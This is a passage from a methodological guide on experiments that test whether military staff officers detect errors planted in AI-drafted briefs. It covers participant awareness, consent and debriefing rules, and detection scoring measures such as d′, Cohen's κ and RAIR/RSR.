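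The experimenter can rotate the order of the errors so that a third of the officers meet each type first, then compare each error in first position with the same error in later positions. Three types can be ordered in six ways, and using all six orders is better than using three because each type then follows each of the others equally often. Bahner and colleagues' results make this worthwhile, since a false grid reference may prepare officers for another false location better than for an omission.

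*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose automated steering fails without warning, notes that participants who keep meeting the same few failures may become highly practised at handling them. Similarly, an experiment that repeats one type of error, such as four false grid references, could end up measuring how well officers learn to check grids.

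Rotation helps only if the analysis treats each position separately. With the invented figures, officers catch an average of 33 percent of first errors and 53 percent of later ones. The overall catch rate is 47 percent if each officer meets three errors and 51 percent if each meets ten. First errors count for less in the overall rate as the number of errors per officer grows, although officers miss two thirds of them in both cases.

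The change can happen within minutes. In *Performance Effects of Imperfect Cross-Modal Sensory Cueing in a Target Detection Simulation*, people looked for targets using cues that were sometimes wrong. Compared with the first five-minute block, they had 45 percent fewer misses in the second and 65 percent fewer in the third. If the three blocks had equal numbers of targets, the average miss rate was 37 percent lower than the rate in the first block. Some of the improvement probably came from practice at finding targets, which an average would also hide.

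### What the later errors are good for

Some researchers may object that once an officer has caught an error, all later data are contaminated, so a study should stop at the first error or discard everything after it.

That is right for estimating how an unsuspecting officer performs, but staff who have used a tool for months have usually caught it in a mistake. A headquarters wants to know how well these staff check the tool's work now, and responses to later errors in an experiment are evidence of that. Manzey and colleagues found that one early failure was followed by more thorough checking for two hours, so the alerted state lasts long enough to study. They caution that in real use such effects develop over months and years. A two-hour session can't show whether an officer who catches an error is still checking carefully three months later.

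The later errors also show whether training works. Wickens recommends exposing people to failures during training, so that a failure in service is not their first. An experimenter can test this by giving half of the officers a practice brief with an error they are certain to discover, then comparing the two groups on the same planted error. If the practice error is a false location, the test should also include an omission, because the officers who had the practice brief may have learned to distrust only locations.

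A study that includes both the first error and errors after an officer has discovered a failure should therefore report a separate catch rate for each. The first-error rate is the better guide for a newly issued tool. After an update that replaces the familiar mistakes with a new kind, experienced users' catch rate may also be closer to the first-error rate, even though they have seen the tool fail many times.

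## What participants are told

An officer who reads a brief to write a plan has a different task from one who has heard that it contains errors. The information officers get beforehand therefore determines which question a study answers. Officers can also guess what they haven't been told, so the experimenter has to find out afterwards what they suspected.

### Five levels of awareness

| What officers hear | Example | Question the study answers |
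|---|---|---|
| Nothing about reliability | "Use this brief to choose a crossing site." | How often do officers check without a prompt? |
| Errors are possible | "An AI drafted this brief. It may contain mistakes." | How well do officers check a tool that carries a standard warning? |
| The error rate | "About 5 percent of this tool's statements are wrong." | Do officers adjust their checking to the tool's record? |
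| The experimenter has planted errors | "We have put errors into some of these briefs." | How well do officers check when they know it is a test? |
| Finding errors is the task | "Mark and correct every error." | How many errors can officers find at best, with this file and this much time? |

Experimenters can measure spontaneous checking only if they leave it optional. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing ground troops or not. The system was right 67 percent of the time in one condition and 84 percent in the other, and the researchers did not tell participants either figure. Participants could review the evidence behind a classification but did not have to.

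Telling participants nothing about possible errors can make an experiment less realistic. If the tool officers use every day carries a notice about mistakes, an experimenter who removes the notice is testing a different product.

A warning can also easily become an instruction. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 139 online participants classified soil samples with an automated system's help. The researchers told them that the system was not always accurate and that they therefore had to survey each sample as well. The second part is an instruction to check everything, which a notice on a chatbot does not include.

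Experimenters sometimes describe the error rate in words. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment with a tool that recommended plans. One group was told that the tool was "highly reliable" and might "occasionally" be wrong, and its true reliability was 90 percent. The other group was told that it was "only reasonably reliable", and its true reliability was 65 percent. Because the description changed along with the reliability, either could have caused a difference between the groups. A percentage is also clearer than "occasionally", which one officer may take to mean one line in ten and another to mean one in a thousand.

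With enough officers, a study can compare several levels of warning to find out why errors are missed. Suppose officers catch 30 percent of errors when they are told nothing, 35 percent after a general warning and 85 percent when their task is to find errors. This would show that they can find most of the errors but that a general warning does little to make them look. If there are only enough officers for two groups, the most informative comparison is between the message officers receive in service and an instruction to find every error.

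### Experiments on warnings and stated error rates

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) is the most direct test of what to tell people. Participants played clinicians and decided whether images of invented tissue samples showed a disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Everyone first passed a practice test, which showed they could do the task without help. An AI then recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more images without the AI.

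The first experiment had 175 students. One group heard that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another heard that 80 percent were correct, and the third heard nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never saw any AI advice.

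| Experiment | Information given | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | Wrong answers on such images after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

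In the first experiment, the information had a modest effect (partial η² = .043, or about 4 percent of the variation left after removing other effects). People who heard "20% wrong" did significantly better than people who heard nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted images. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the data do not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. They cite two earlier papers by Kim and Song that also found no difference between the two wordings.

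Participants also estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group that had been told nothing came closest, estimating 22 percent when the true figure was 17 percent, yet it had followed the wrong advice most often. People can evidently estimate a tool's error rate fairly well without recognising the particular cases in which it fails.

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment (p = .005, partial η² = .039). In the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. The difference between the two results could be due to chance. Pooling them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points (95 percent interval roughly 1 to 16). Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these images as people who worked without the AI.

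The warnings did not noticeably increase mistakes in cases where the AI was right, but participants could check each recommendation by looking at the picture beside it. An officer who needs three minutes to check a line may respond to a warning by doubting lines without checking them, which would increase the number of false alarms.

Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions in their review. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better, and helped people check for errors in three kinds of task. Telling officers in an experiment to "watch the grid references" therefore probably changes their behaviour much more than telling them that AI can be wrong.

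*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons disclaimers may fail. People who see the same disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it, or they may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

### What disclosing an aid's reliability changed

In experiments with simulated rifle-mounted aids that help soldiers tell friends from enemies, defence researchers told some participants how reliable the aid was. They also examined whether participants' response bias (their criterion) could indicate how much they relied on the aid.

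Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used a similar design with naval mines. Seventy people from a Canadian university searched sonar images, half of which contained a mine, while an aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The aid had the same sensitivity throughout (d′ = 2.00) and was right on 83 percent of images. In one block of 100 images it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in the other it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. Before each block, the researchers told only one group which setting the aid was using.

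Among people who were told nothing, the criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01 when the aid gave more false alarms, so they too became readier to report a mine. Among informed people, it fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 (for the difference between the groups, p = .021, partial η² = .08). Informed people also trusted the aid more (p = .040, partial η² = .06). Disclosure did not significantly affect sensitivity, but it did affect how readily people reported a mine, so catch rates can depend on disclosure as well as on the error rate and the stakes.

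The script in this experiment misstated the false alarm rate at the higher setting. Participants were told to expect false alarms on 24 percent "of the trials", but the true rate was 24 percent of the images without a mine, or 12 percent of all images. A script about briefs likewise has to specify whether its rate is a percentage of statements or of whole briefs.

### How officers become suspicious without being told

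An officer may conclude that someone is testing them if a brief gives ten times the plausible amount of fuel for two days, or if one sentence reads differently from those around it. Catching an ordinary-looking planted error can have a similar effect, as the previous section described.

Officers can also learn from the paperwork that they are meant to look for errors, even if the briefing script doesn't mention them. A consent form headed "Detecting errors in AI-generated briefs" makes this clear, as does a box beside every line for marking it wrong. In a study of spontaneous checking, the experimenter should take the main measure from the plan that officers produce, and give them an ordinary way to raise queries, such as a message to the operations officer.

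A study that is openly about trust also invites suspicion. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire and behaviour to measure how much 24 US Army aviators trusted automation that took over cockpit tasks. That is a sensible way to study trust, but officers who answer questions about their trust in an AI between briefs may start to wonder whether it deserves any, so such questions belong after the last brief.

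Members of the same unit may also tell each other about the errors. If ten officers take part on Monday and ten more on Thursday, the second group may arrive knowing that the enemy tank company is shown in the wrong place. Testing everyone at once is the best protection. If that is impossible, the experimenter can use different errors in later sessions and compare the share caught in each session. A rise from 30 percent on Monday to 60 percent on Thursday would suggest that word had spread, unless the Thursday group was more experienced.

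### Checking for suspicion

After the last brief, the experimenter can ask a series of questions that become more specific:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything in the briefs strike you as unusual?
3. Did you think at any point that someone had put errors in on purpose?
4. When did you first think so, and why?
5. Had you heard anything about the study beforehand?

Officers should answer each question before seeing the next, without being able to go back, because the third question gives the answer to the first. An officer who volunteers "you were checking whether we'd catch the AI out" was probably suspicious, but one who agrees only at the third question may have got the idea from the question itself. Whoever sorts the answers should not know which officers caught the errors, and should define "suspicious" before looking at any results.

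Removing suspicious officers from the analysis can make the catch rate too low, because catching an error can make an officer suspicious. Suppose 100 officers read a brief with one planted error. Twenty have heard rumours, and 16 of them catch it. Of the other 80, 24 catch it, so the true catch rate for officers with no prior suspicion is 30 percent. Afterwards, all 20 who heard rumours report suspicion, as do 12 of the 24 who caught the error without hearing any. The catch rate is 40 percent with everyone included, and 18 percent (12 out of 68) without the 32 who reported suspicion.

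In this example the true figure lies between the two, so a study should report both. The question about timing helps to separate officers who arrived suspicious from those whom the error alerted. A group that reads only clean briefs also helps, because no planted error can have alerted its members. If 20 percent of them report suspicion, then about 20 of the 32 suspicious officers in the other group probably had a reason other than the error.

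The group with clean briefs also shows how often officers flag correct statements when they expect errors. In a hypothetical experiment, officers who are told nothing catch 40 percent of planted errors, and officers who are told about the planting catch 70 percent. Comparable officers given a clean 50-line brief flag one line if told nothing and six if told to expect planted errors. Combining the catch rates with these false-alarm rates (2 and 12 percent) gives a d′ of 1.80 for the uninformed officers and 1.70 for the informed ones. Knowing about the planting made officers more willing to flag lines but no better at telling false ones from true ones. At three minutes a line, someone would spend an extra 15 minutes on queries about correct statements.

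### Consent to incomplete disclosure

The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's guidance, *Use of debriefing in the consent process*, defines incomplete disclosure as withholding the real purpose or nature of the research, whereas deception misleads participants. Telling participants "an AI drafted this brief and we edited it" would be incomplete disclosure if researchers didn't mention that their edits added errors. Telling them "this is the AI's unaltered output" would be deception, because it is false.

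US military researchers must follow Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 and part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Both applied to Vogl and colleagues' study, which an Army institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, approved in June 2025. Part 219 (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2022) offers two routes for a study that conceals its purpose.

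The first is an exemption for brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree to take part. The researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. Researchers must also meet conditions on the data, either by making the data anonymous or by having a board review the privacy safeguards. If the study involves deception, the exemption applies only when participants agree in advance to being unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purposes. An officer who signs that agreement minutes before reading a brief will wonder which part is false. Collecting the agreement weeks earlier, for a programme of several studies, should make officers less suspicious of any one brief.

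The second route is a full review, in which the board allows the consent form to omit the real purpose. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, and it must not harm participants' rights or welfare. It must also be impracticable without the omission. Participants must receive the missing information afterwards whenever appropriate, and research that uses identifiable information must meet a further condition. To show that the omission is necessary, the experimenter can explain that testing officers who know about the errors would answer a different research question.

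A board cannot drop the general requirements for consent, including the requirement to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Whether a reasonable officer would want to know about planted errors is debatable. The case for not mentioning them is good if the scenario is fictional and nobody outside the research team sees individual scores, but much weaker if a poor score could reach the officer's commander.

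Part 219 also lets a board waive consent entirely. That is seldom an option for such an experiment, because a separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 980, generally bars the department from funding experiments on people who have not given informed consent in advance.

Some tests of staff may fall outside these rules, because Part 219 does not count authorised operational activities in support of defence missions as research. Each agency determines which activities qualify, and an experiment does not qualify just because it is called "training". A test that a headquarters runs on its own staff to improve its own procedures might qualify, but the unit should get a decision from the responsible office before it starts.

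### Subordinates as participants

Part 219 requires researchers to minimise coercion and undue influence, and to tell people that they can refuse or leave without penalty. A captain may not believe this assurance if their colonel has announced the study. Instruction 3216.02 therefore prohibits superiors from influencing subordinates' decisions to take part and from being present during recruitment and consent.

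When an experiment is part of a compulsory exercise, the commander can order officers to attend but not to become research participants. Officers who decline should do the same planning work, but the researchers should not keep their data, and the commander should not learn who declined. The researchers should withhold individual scores from the chain of command, because a record that a named officer planned a crossing in front of enemy tanks could damage that officer's career.

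Rank can also distort the measurement. If the brief comes from the colonel's office, an officer may accept a false line out of deference to the colonel. If a researcher hands out the briefs instead, that explanation is removed, but the exercise is less like ordinary staff work.

### Correcting what officers have learned

Under UMBC's guidance, researchers should provide a debriefing statement that explains in plain language what they were studying and how they deceived participants, and gives contacts for questions. An experiment with planted errors also needs a correction sheet that lists each false line with the true version and the document that proves it.

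Officers need the whole sheet, including corrections to errors they appeared to reject, because they may have rejected them for the wrong reasons. The sheet should also confirm which surprising statements were true, and correct any mistakes the AI made on its own that were found later. A false grid reference in a fictional scenario is unlikely to do harm after the exercise, but an officer might remember a rule from an invented doctrine paragraph and apply it to a real river crossing.

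Correcting the planted errors deserves effort because people can keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, one group learned the correct rule during practice and then received the AI's advice without a warning. After the AI was off, they still misclassified 24 percent of the affected images, compared with 6 percent for people who had never had its advice. The experimenter can therefore finish with a few questions on the doctrine concerned and go over any wrong answers. It also makes sense to collect the false briefs so that no copy ends up in a unit's shared folder.

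Officers debriefed right away can tell colleagues who have yet to take part about the planted errors, but waiting leaves them with false beliefs. If everyone takes part on the same day, the experimenter can debrief them together that evening. If the study has to run for weeks, it is better to leave out invented doctrine than to send officers back to duty believing it.

### Whether deception is worth it

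Officers who have been deceived in an experiment may distrust correct briefs afterwards, and staff work depends on people believing what their headquarters sends them. They may also distrust the next research team, which would make later experiments harder to interpret. There is also a moral objection that people cannot fully consent to something the researcher has hidden from them.

The argument for concealing the errors is that no other method shows what officers do when they have no particular reason to check the AI's statements. Asking officers who know about the errors to pretend they don't is unlikely to work. If staffs routinely pass on false AI statements, somebody may die because of one, and it is much better to discover the problem in a harmless exercise.

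Experimenters can study the same question with less deception in several ways. They can use errors the AI itself made on tasks with settled answers, so that nobody has to write falsehoods, though participants still aren't told which outputs are wrong. Officers can consent at the start of a course to the possible use of altered material in some of the year's exercises, without being told which ones. (A later section covers the further problems raised by unannounced drills in real workplaces.) Experimenters can also give every participant a truthful notice: "An AI drafted these briefs and we edited them for this study. As in normal use, they may contain mistakes. We will explain the full purpose afterwards."

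The truthful notice is the best default. General warnings changed behaviour only modestly in the experiments above, so the notice should reduce the study's realism little, and not at all if the tool in service carries a similar one. However, those warnings mentioned only that an AI might be wrong, and an officer may react more strongly to reading that a researcher has edited the text. To test this before the main study, the experimenter can give the notice to two small groups of officers, leaving out the sentence about editing for one group, and compare how many correct lines each group queries.

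## Scoring detection, acceptance and correction

Suppose two officers each send their brigade across the river in front of the enemy tank company. One never questioned the false grid reference, while the other doubted it, opened the patrol report, misread the grid and went ahead. A study that scores only the final order records the same failure for both, although a prompt to check could have helped only the first officer. To tell such cases apart, the experimenter has to record what officers do between reading the error and issuing the order.

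### From doubt to the final order

Blanchard and colleagues' distinction between doubt, checking and reliance covers part of this sequence. People can doubt an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without checking anything. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and mark all of them as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining doubt. None of the 18 examines all three.

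An error that an officer detects can still end up in the plan, so the experimenter should also record whether the officer corrects it and whether the order still depends on it. The table uses invented figures to trace the false grid reference through two units of 100 officers each.

| Stage | Evidence | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the grid | A query, a note in the margin, or an answer after the last brief | 35 | 80 |
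| Checks it | A log showing that the officer opened the patrol report | 32 | 75 |
| Finds the fault | A flag saying that the report gives a different grid | 30 | 30 |
| Corrects it | The true grid in the edited brief | 28 | 28 |
| Keeps it out of the decision | An order, map and fire plan that don't use the false grid | 25 | 25 |

Both units keep the error out of the decision 25 times in 100. Most officers in Unit A never doubt the line, so a prompt to check might help them. Officers in Unit B check but miss the error, so extra time or a clearer patrol report would probably help them more.

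Officers can skip stages. Some open every report out of habit, without doubting anything, so the experimenter should record each stage directly instead of inferring it from a later one.

Doubt leaves the least evidence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a small cluster of users (N = 9) paused for a long time, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then adopted its wrong answer. The log recorded their hesitation, but it wasn't visible in their final answers. Pasting also varied with reliance. In a trip-planning task, people who kept many of the planted errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. But an officer may also paste a whole paragraph after checking it, so pasting is weak evidence of any one person's reliance.

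Self-reports of reliance and trust questionnaires both predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI's advice.

### Rules for hard cases

Coding is easier in two steps. Raters first record whether the officer kept, changed, deleted or queried the line, and copy out any reason the officer gave. They compare this record with the answer key only once it is complete. Most coding difficulties come from four kinds of response.

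| What the officer does | Found the fault | Corrected the error | Accepted the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the false fuel total to 24,000 litres "to have a reserve" | No | Yes | No |
| Writes "verify this" beside the false grid, then uses it in the order | No | No | Yes |
| Cuts the paragraph with the false grid to save space | No | No | No |
| Picks the right crossing for its better road, but leaves the false grid on the map | No | No | Yes |

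The officer who doubles the fuel total reaches the right figure by luck, and would presumably have doubled a correct total too. Researchers can measure how common this habit is by giving other officers the version without the planted error.

Checking reviewers' stated reasons can lower a detection score. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers financial documents in which AI agents had changed the applicant's identity. The reviewers did not know about the changes. They returned 132 judgements and marked 15 files as suspicious. Ren and colleagues then compared each stated reason with the original document. In three of the 15 cases, the reviewer had objected only to something that was also in the original, such as a large transfer. Counting labels alone would have credited the reviewers with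 15 detections instead of 12.

In seven of the cases that Ren and colleagues counted as valid, the reviewer cited a real mismatch between account numbers but also complained of shading or cropping that was in the original too. An officer's objection should likewise count as valid if it includes one sound reason.

A query should count as finding the fault only if it says what is wrong, for example "the patrol report has a different grid". A vague "verify this" shows only doubt. In the loan study, two files marked "insufficient information" had notes describing a real mismatch. Counting them raises the catches from 12 to 14, or from 9.1 to 10.6 percent of judgements. Experimenters should report both figures, as Ren and colleagues did.

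If officers can send queries during the exercise, whoever answers can reply "Which part, and why?" to every vague query, including those about correct lines. This invites the officer to be specific without revealing whether the doubt is justified.

Requiring a sound reason for each hit would make everyone's d′ too low. It would reduce hits but leave false alarms unchanged, because there is no sound reason for flagging a correct line. It is better to calculate d′ from flags alone and report separately how many hits had a sound reason.

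Vague queries need their own scoring rule. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged whether a teammate was a human or an AI, and could answer "not sure". The researchers reported those answers but left them out of d′. Leaving vague queries out when scoring a brief would remove the lines officers found hardest. An alternative is to calculate d′ twice, counting every vague query as a flag the first time and as no flag the second, whether the line is true or false.

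For two of their tasks, Liu and colleagues divided the number of planted errors left in a participant's final text by the number planted. This measure doesn't distinguish errors that participants noticed from errors they deleted without noticing, so someone who summarises half of an article and ignores the rest will seem to have resisted about half of the errors. The clean twin again provides a baseline, showing how often people cut the same passage when it contains no error. If 30 percent of officers cut the paragraph with the false grid and 25 percent cut it with the true one, the falsehood accounts for only about 5 of those 30 percentage points.

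The experimenter can also question participants about their work. In the test that Peh and colleagues designed, candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI and then answer questions about what they submitted. An answer is right if it describes the work correctly, even where the work is wrong. An officer who deliberately cut the paragraph about a tank company can explain why the order doesn't mention it. The cut may still do harm, because it leaves the artillery without a target, so raters should record the omission of a necessary fact as a separate fault.

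**A correct decision despite an accepted error.** The officer who picks the right crossing because of its road has still issued a map that shows the tanks in the wrong place, and somebody else may act on it. Raters should record the accepted error and the correct decision separately. If they scored only the choice of site, an officer who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

Before coding starts, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as one error, because the definition can change the count considerably. *One note in three* (2026), a study of notes written by three AI medical scribes, reports 618 verified findings. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would resolve, about 265 distinct errors remained, while grouping by similar wording left between 352 and 529. The single-correction test suits planted errors well, because a false grid reference that appears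 in the text, on the map and in the fire plan then counts as one error and can earn only one hit.

### Raters and their agreement

Raters who know that an officer was warned may read "check grid?" as detecting the error, but read the same words from an unwarned officer as a passing remark. They should receive the responses in random order, without names, ranks or groups. Describing each response before scoring it also helps, because a rater can record that an officer changed 472 816 to 427 816 without knowing which grid is correct.

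At least two raters should independently code the same responses, or a large random sample of them. Raw agreement can look high just because most responses fall into one category. Suppose two raters each code 10 of 100 responses as "found the fault", but only five are the same responses. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet on half of the responses that either would call a catch, or more, they disagree. Cohen's κ allows for agreement by chance:

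κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both raters would say "found" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not found" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so pₑ is 0.82 and κ is only 0.44. A study should report κ for each stage, because raters will probably agree more on whether the order contains a false grid than on whether an officer gave a sound reason.

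In the loan study, the first author and an AI model sorted the reviewers' reasons into categories and agreed on all 17 files that the reviewers had not cleared. But the first author alone decided whether each reason matched a real edit, and the main result depends on those decisions.

When a rater is unsure, Peh and colleagues refer the case to the person responsible for the test, whose ruling then applies to all similar cases. In an experiment, whoever makes the ruling should not know the officer's group either, and raters should recode any earlier cases the ruling covers.

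A language model can do some of the coding. Liu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to search travel plans for planted errors. Peh and colleagues advise using a marker from a different model family than the AI that drafted the work, because language models tend to favour their own text. Human raters should still code a sample so that the experimenter can report the model's agreement with them.

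Clerical slips can matter more than disagreements between raters. One loan reviewer reported mislabelling some results, and the correction changed 18 files from suspicious to clear, cutting the study's total number of suspicious judgements from 33 to 15. Officers should confirm their labels before the debriefing, while they still don't know the answers.

### Calculating d′ from a short brief

A brief has 40 statements, of which eight are planted errors and 32 are correct. Officer C flags six of the errors and four correct statements. Officer D flags all eight errors and 20 correct statements.

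The usual formula for d′ fails for Officer D, because z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds ½ to each count and 1 to each total:

H = (hits + ½) / (planted errors + 1)

FA = (false alarms + ½) / (correct statements + 1)

| | Officer C | Officer D |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| False alarms | 4 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Corrected hit rate | 6.5 / 9 = 0.722 | 8.5 / 9 = 0.944 |
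| Corrected false-alarm rate | 4.5 / 33 = 0.136 | 20.5 / 33 = 0.621 |
| z(H) | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| z(FA) | −1.10 | 0.31 |
| d′ | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| c | 0.25 | −0.95 |

Officer D has more hits but discriminates worse, because D flags most of the correct statements as well.

One brief is too little to rank the two officers on ability; a fair comparison would need several. The difference of 0.40 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference of 1.20 in c has a standard error of about 0.5, so it is much safer to say that D flags more readily.

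The correction has to apply to everyone, including officers whose rates are not 0 or 1. Officer C's d′ would be 1.82 without it, and comparing that with D's corrected 1.28 would exaggerate the gap. The correction also limits how high a score can go. An officer who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.76 on this brief but 3.32 on a brief with three errors and 32 correct statements. Groups compared on d′ should therefore read the same numbers of true and false statements.

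### What to divide by

The same behaviour can produce very different percentages. Suppose officers make 100 choices between two crossing sites. Each time, they use the scenario file to choose a site, read an AI brief that recommends one, and choose again. The brief is wrong 20 times. In 12 of those cases the officer's first choice is right, and in six of the 12 the officer switches to the wrong site. In the other eight the first choice is wrong, and the officer keeps it in seven. When the brief is right, the first choice is wrong 16 times, and the officer switches to the right site in 10 of those cases.

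| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all choices | 13 of 100 (13%) |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of choices with wrong advice | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Right first choices abandoned, as a share of those that met wrong advice | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Right first choices abandoned, as a share of all cases where the officer and the brief first disagreed | 6 of 28 (21%) |

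The 13 percent tells a commander how often a bad recommendation ends up in a plan. It would fall by half if the brief were wrong half as often, even if officers were no more careful. The 65 percent doesn't depend on the error rate in that way, so it is the better measure of how officers handle wrong advice. The 50 percent shows how often the brief talks an officer out of a right answer. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in the way that gives 21 percent here. That figure also depends on how often officers are wrong when the brief is right, so it can change although their response to wrong advice stays the same. (The section on published experiments applies these distinctions to a study at West Point.)

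A single score for responses to both right and wrong advice can hide a failure to get better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

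An acceptance rate alone does not show how well participants can tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) judged answers that an AI had extracted from science articles, and about 30 percent of the answers were wrong. A perfect judge would accept about 70 percent of them, but someone who accepted 70 percent at random would have the same acceptance rate and be right only about 58 percent of the time. The researchers recorded accuracy, acceptance, response time and confidence separately.

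Errors that nobody could have found also enlarge the denominator and so lower the detection rate. In 31 of the 132 loan judgements, Ren and colleagues' checks found no inconsistency for the reviewer to notice. Excluding those judgements raises the share with a valid concern from 10.6 to 13.9 percent. Reviewers raised a valid concern in 39 percent of files that contradicted themselves, but in only 6 percent of files where the inconsistency showed only in comparison with another document. A study of AI briefs could usefully report the same split, since an officer can spot some planted errors from the brief alone and others only by opening the file.

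### Measures that use a first answer

An officer who ends up at the wrong crossing after reading a wrong brief may have intended to go there anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They calculate two shares:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

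Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the crossing example, RAIR is 10 of 16, or 63 percent, and RSR is 6 of 12, or 50 percent. Both measures leave out every case in which the officer and the brief agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

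Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with AI advice that was wrong for half of the reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR, which tracks acceptance of right advice, from 30 to 39 percent (p = .05). RSR, which tracks resistance to wrong advice, fell from 72 to 69 percent, which could be chance.

Other explanations can involve a trade-off between RAIR and RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples increased RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Someone who looked only at RAIR would have recommended the examples.

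For numbers, a first answer allows a finer measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An officer who first estimates 24,000 litres of fuel, reads a false total of 12,000 in the brief and settles on 18,000 gives the brief a weight of 0.5. The officer has moved halfway towards the false total, and a score of "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this.

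These measures have a serious limitation in staff work. An officer has to read the file to choose a crossing site from it, and that reading includes much of the checking that the experimenter wants to observe. Few serving officers would read the file and choose a site before opening an AI brief. It is also impossible to give a first answer for each of 50 statements. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used reliance measures for tasks with fixed answers, and that generated text may need different measures.

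RAIR and RSR therefore suit a study of whether a brief leads officers to abandon a sound plan. A comparison group that works from the file without the AI is safer for a study of whether officers check a brief at all, because it shows how often officers get the decision wrong unaided without changing how the others read the brief.

### Weighting errors by consequence

Officer C missed two of the eight errors, so C's unweighted hit rate is 75 percent regardless of which two they were. Experts might instead give the six minor errors a weight of 1 each and the two serious ones, the tank company's location and the invented doctrine rule, a weight of 10 each, for a total of 26. C would then score 24 of 26, or 92 percent, if the missed errors were minor, but 6 of 26, or 23 percent, if they were the serious ones.

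Scorers can weight false alarms too. If they deduct a quarter of a point for each needless query, Officer D loses 5 points for 20 false alarms. Officer C loses 3 points for mistakes if the missed errors were minor and 21 if they were serious. So D may do less damage on this brief, despite being worse at telling errors from correct material.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between losses from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and losses from following it in the wrong cases. If a brief contains eight errors and an officer flags eight lines, four of which are actually correct, the officer has flagged the right number of lines. The loss comes only from choosing some of the wrong lines, so telling the officer to be more suspicious would not help.

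Peh and colleagues cap the score of any work that contains a serious error, instead of deducting points. They call an error in the finished work serious if somebody can point to it, it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. Under this rule, an order that placed the tank company opposite the wrong site could not pass, however many minor errors the officer caught. Peh and colleagues have tried their grading rules only on simulated candidates, and experts may disagree about which errors are serious.

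A weighted score is worth reporting alongside the plain hit and false-alarm rates, but not in place of them. The experts have to set the weights before anyone sees the results, because Officer C's weighted catch rate can be 23 or 92 percent depending on which errors the experts call serious.

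## A worked design with numbers

The study in this section and its results are invented to show the arithmetic. The study measures how often staff officers catch the first false statement in an AI tool's drafts after a run of good work.

### Products, errors and groups

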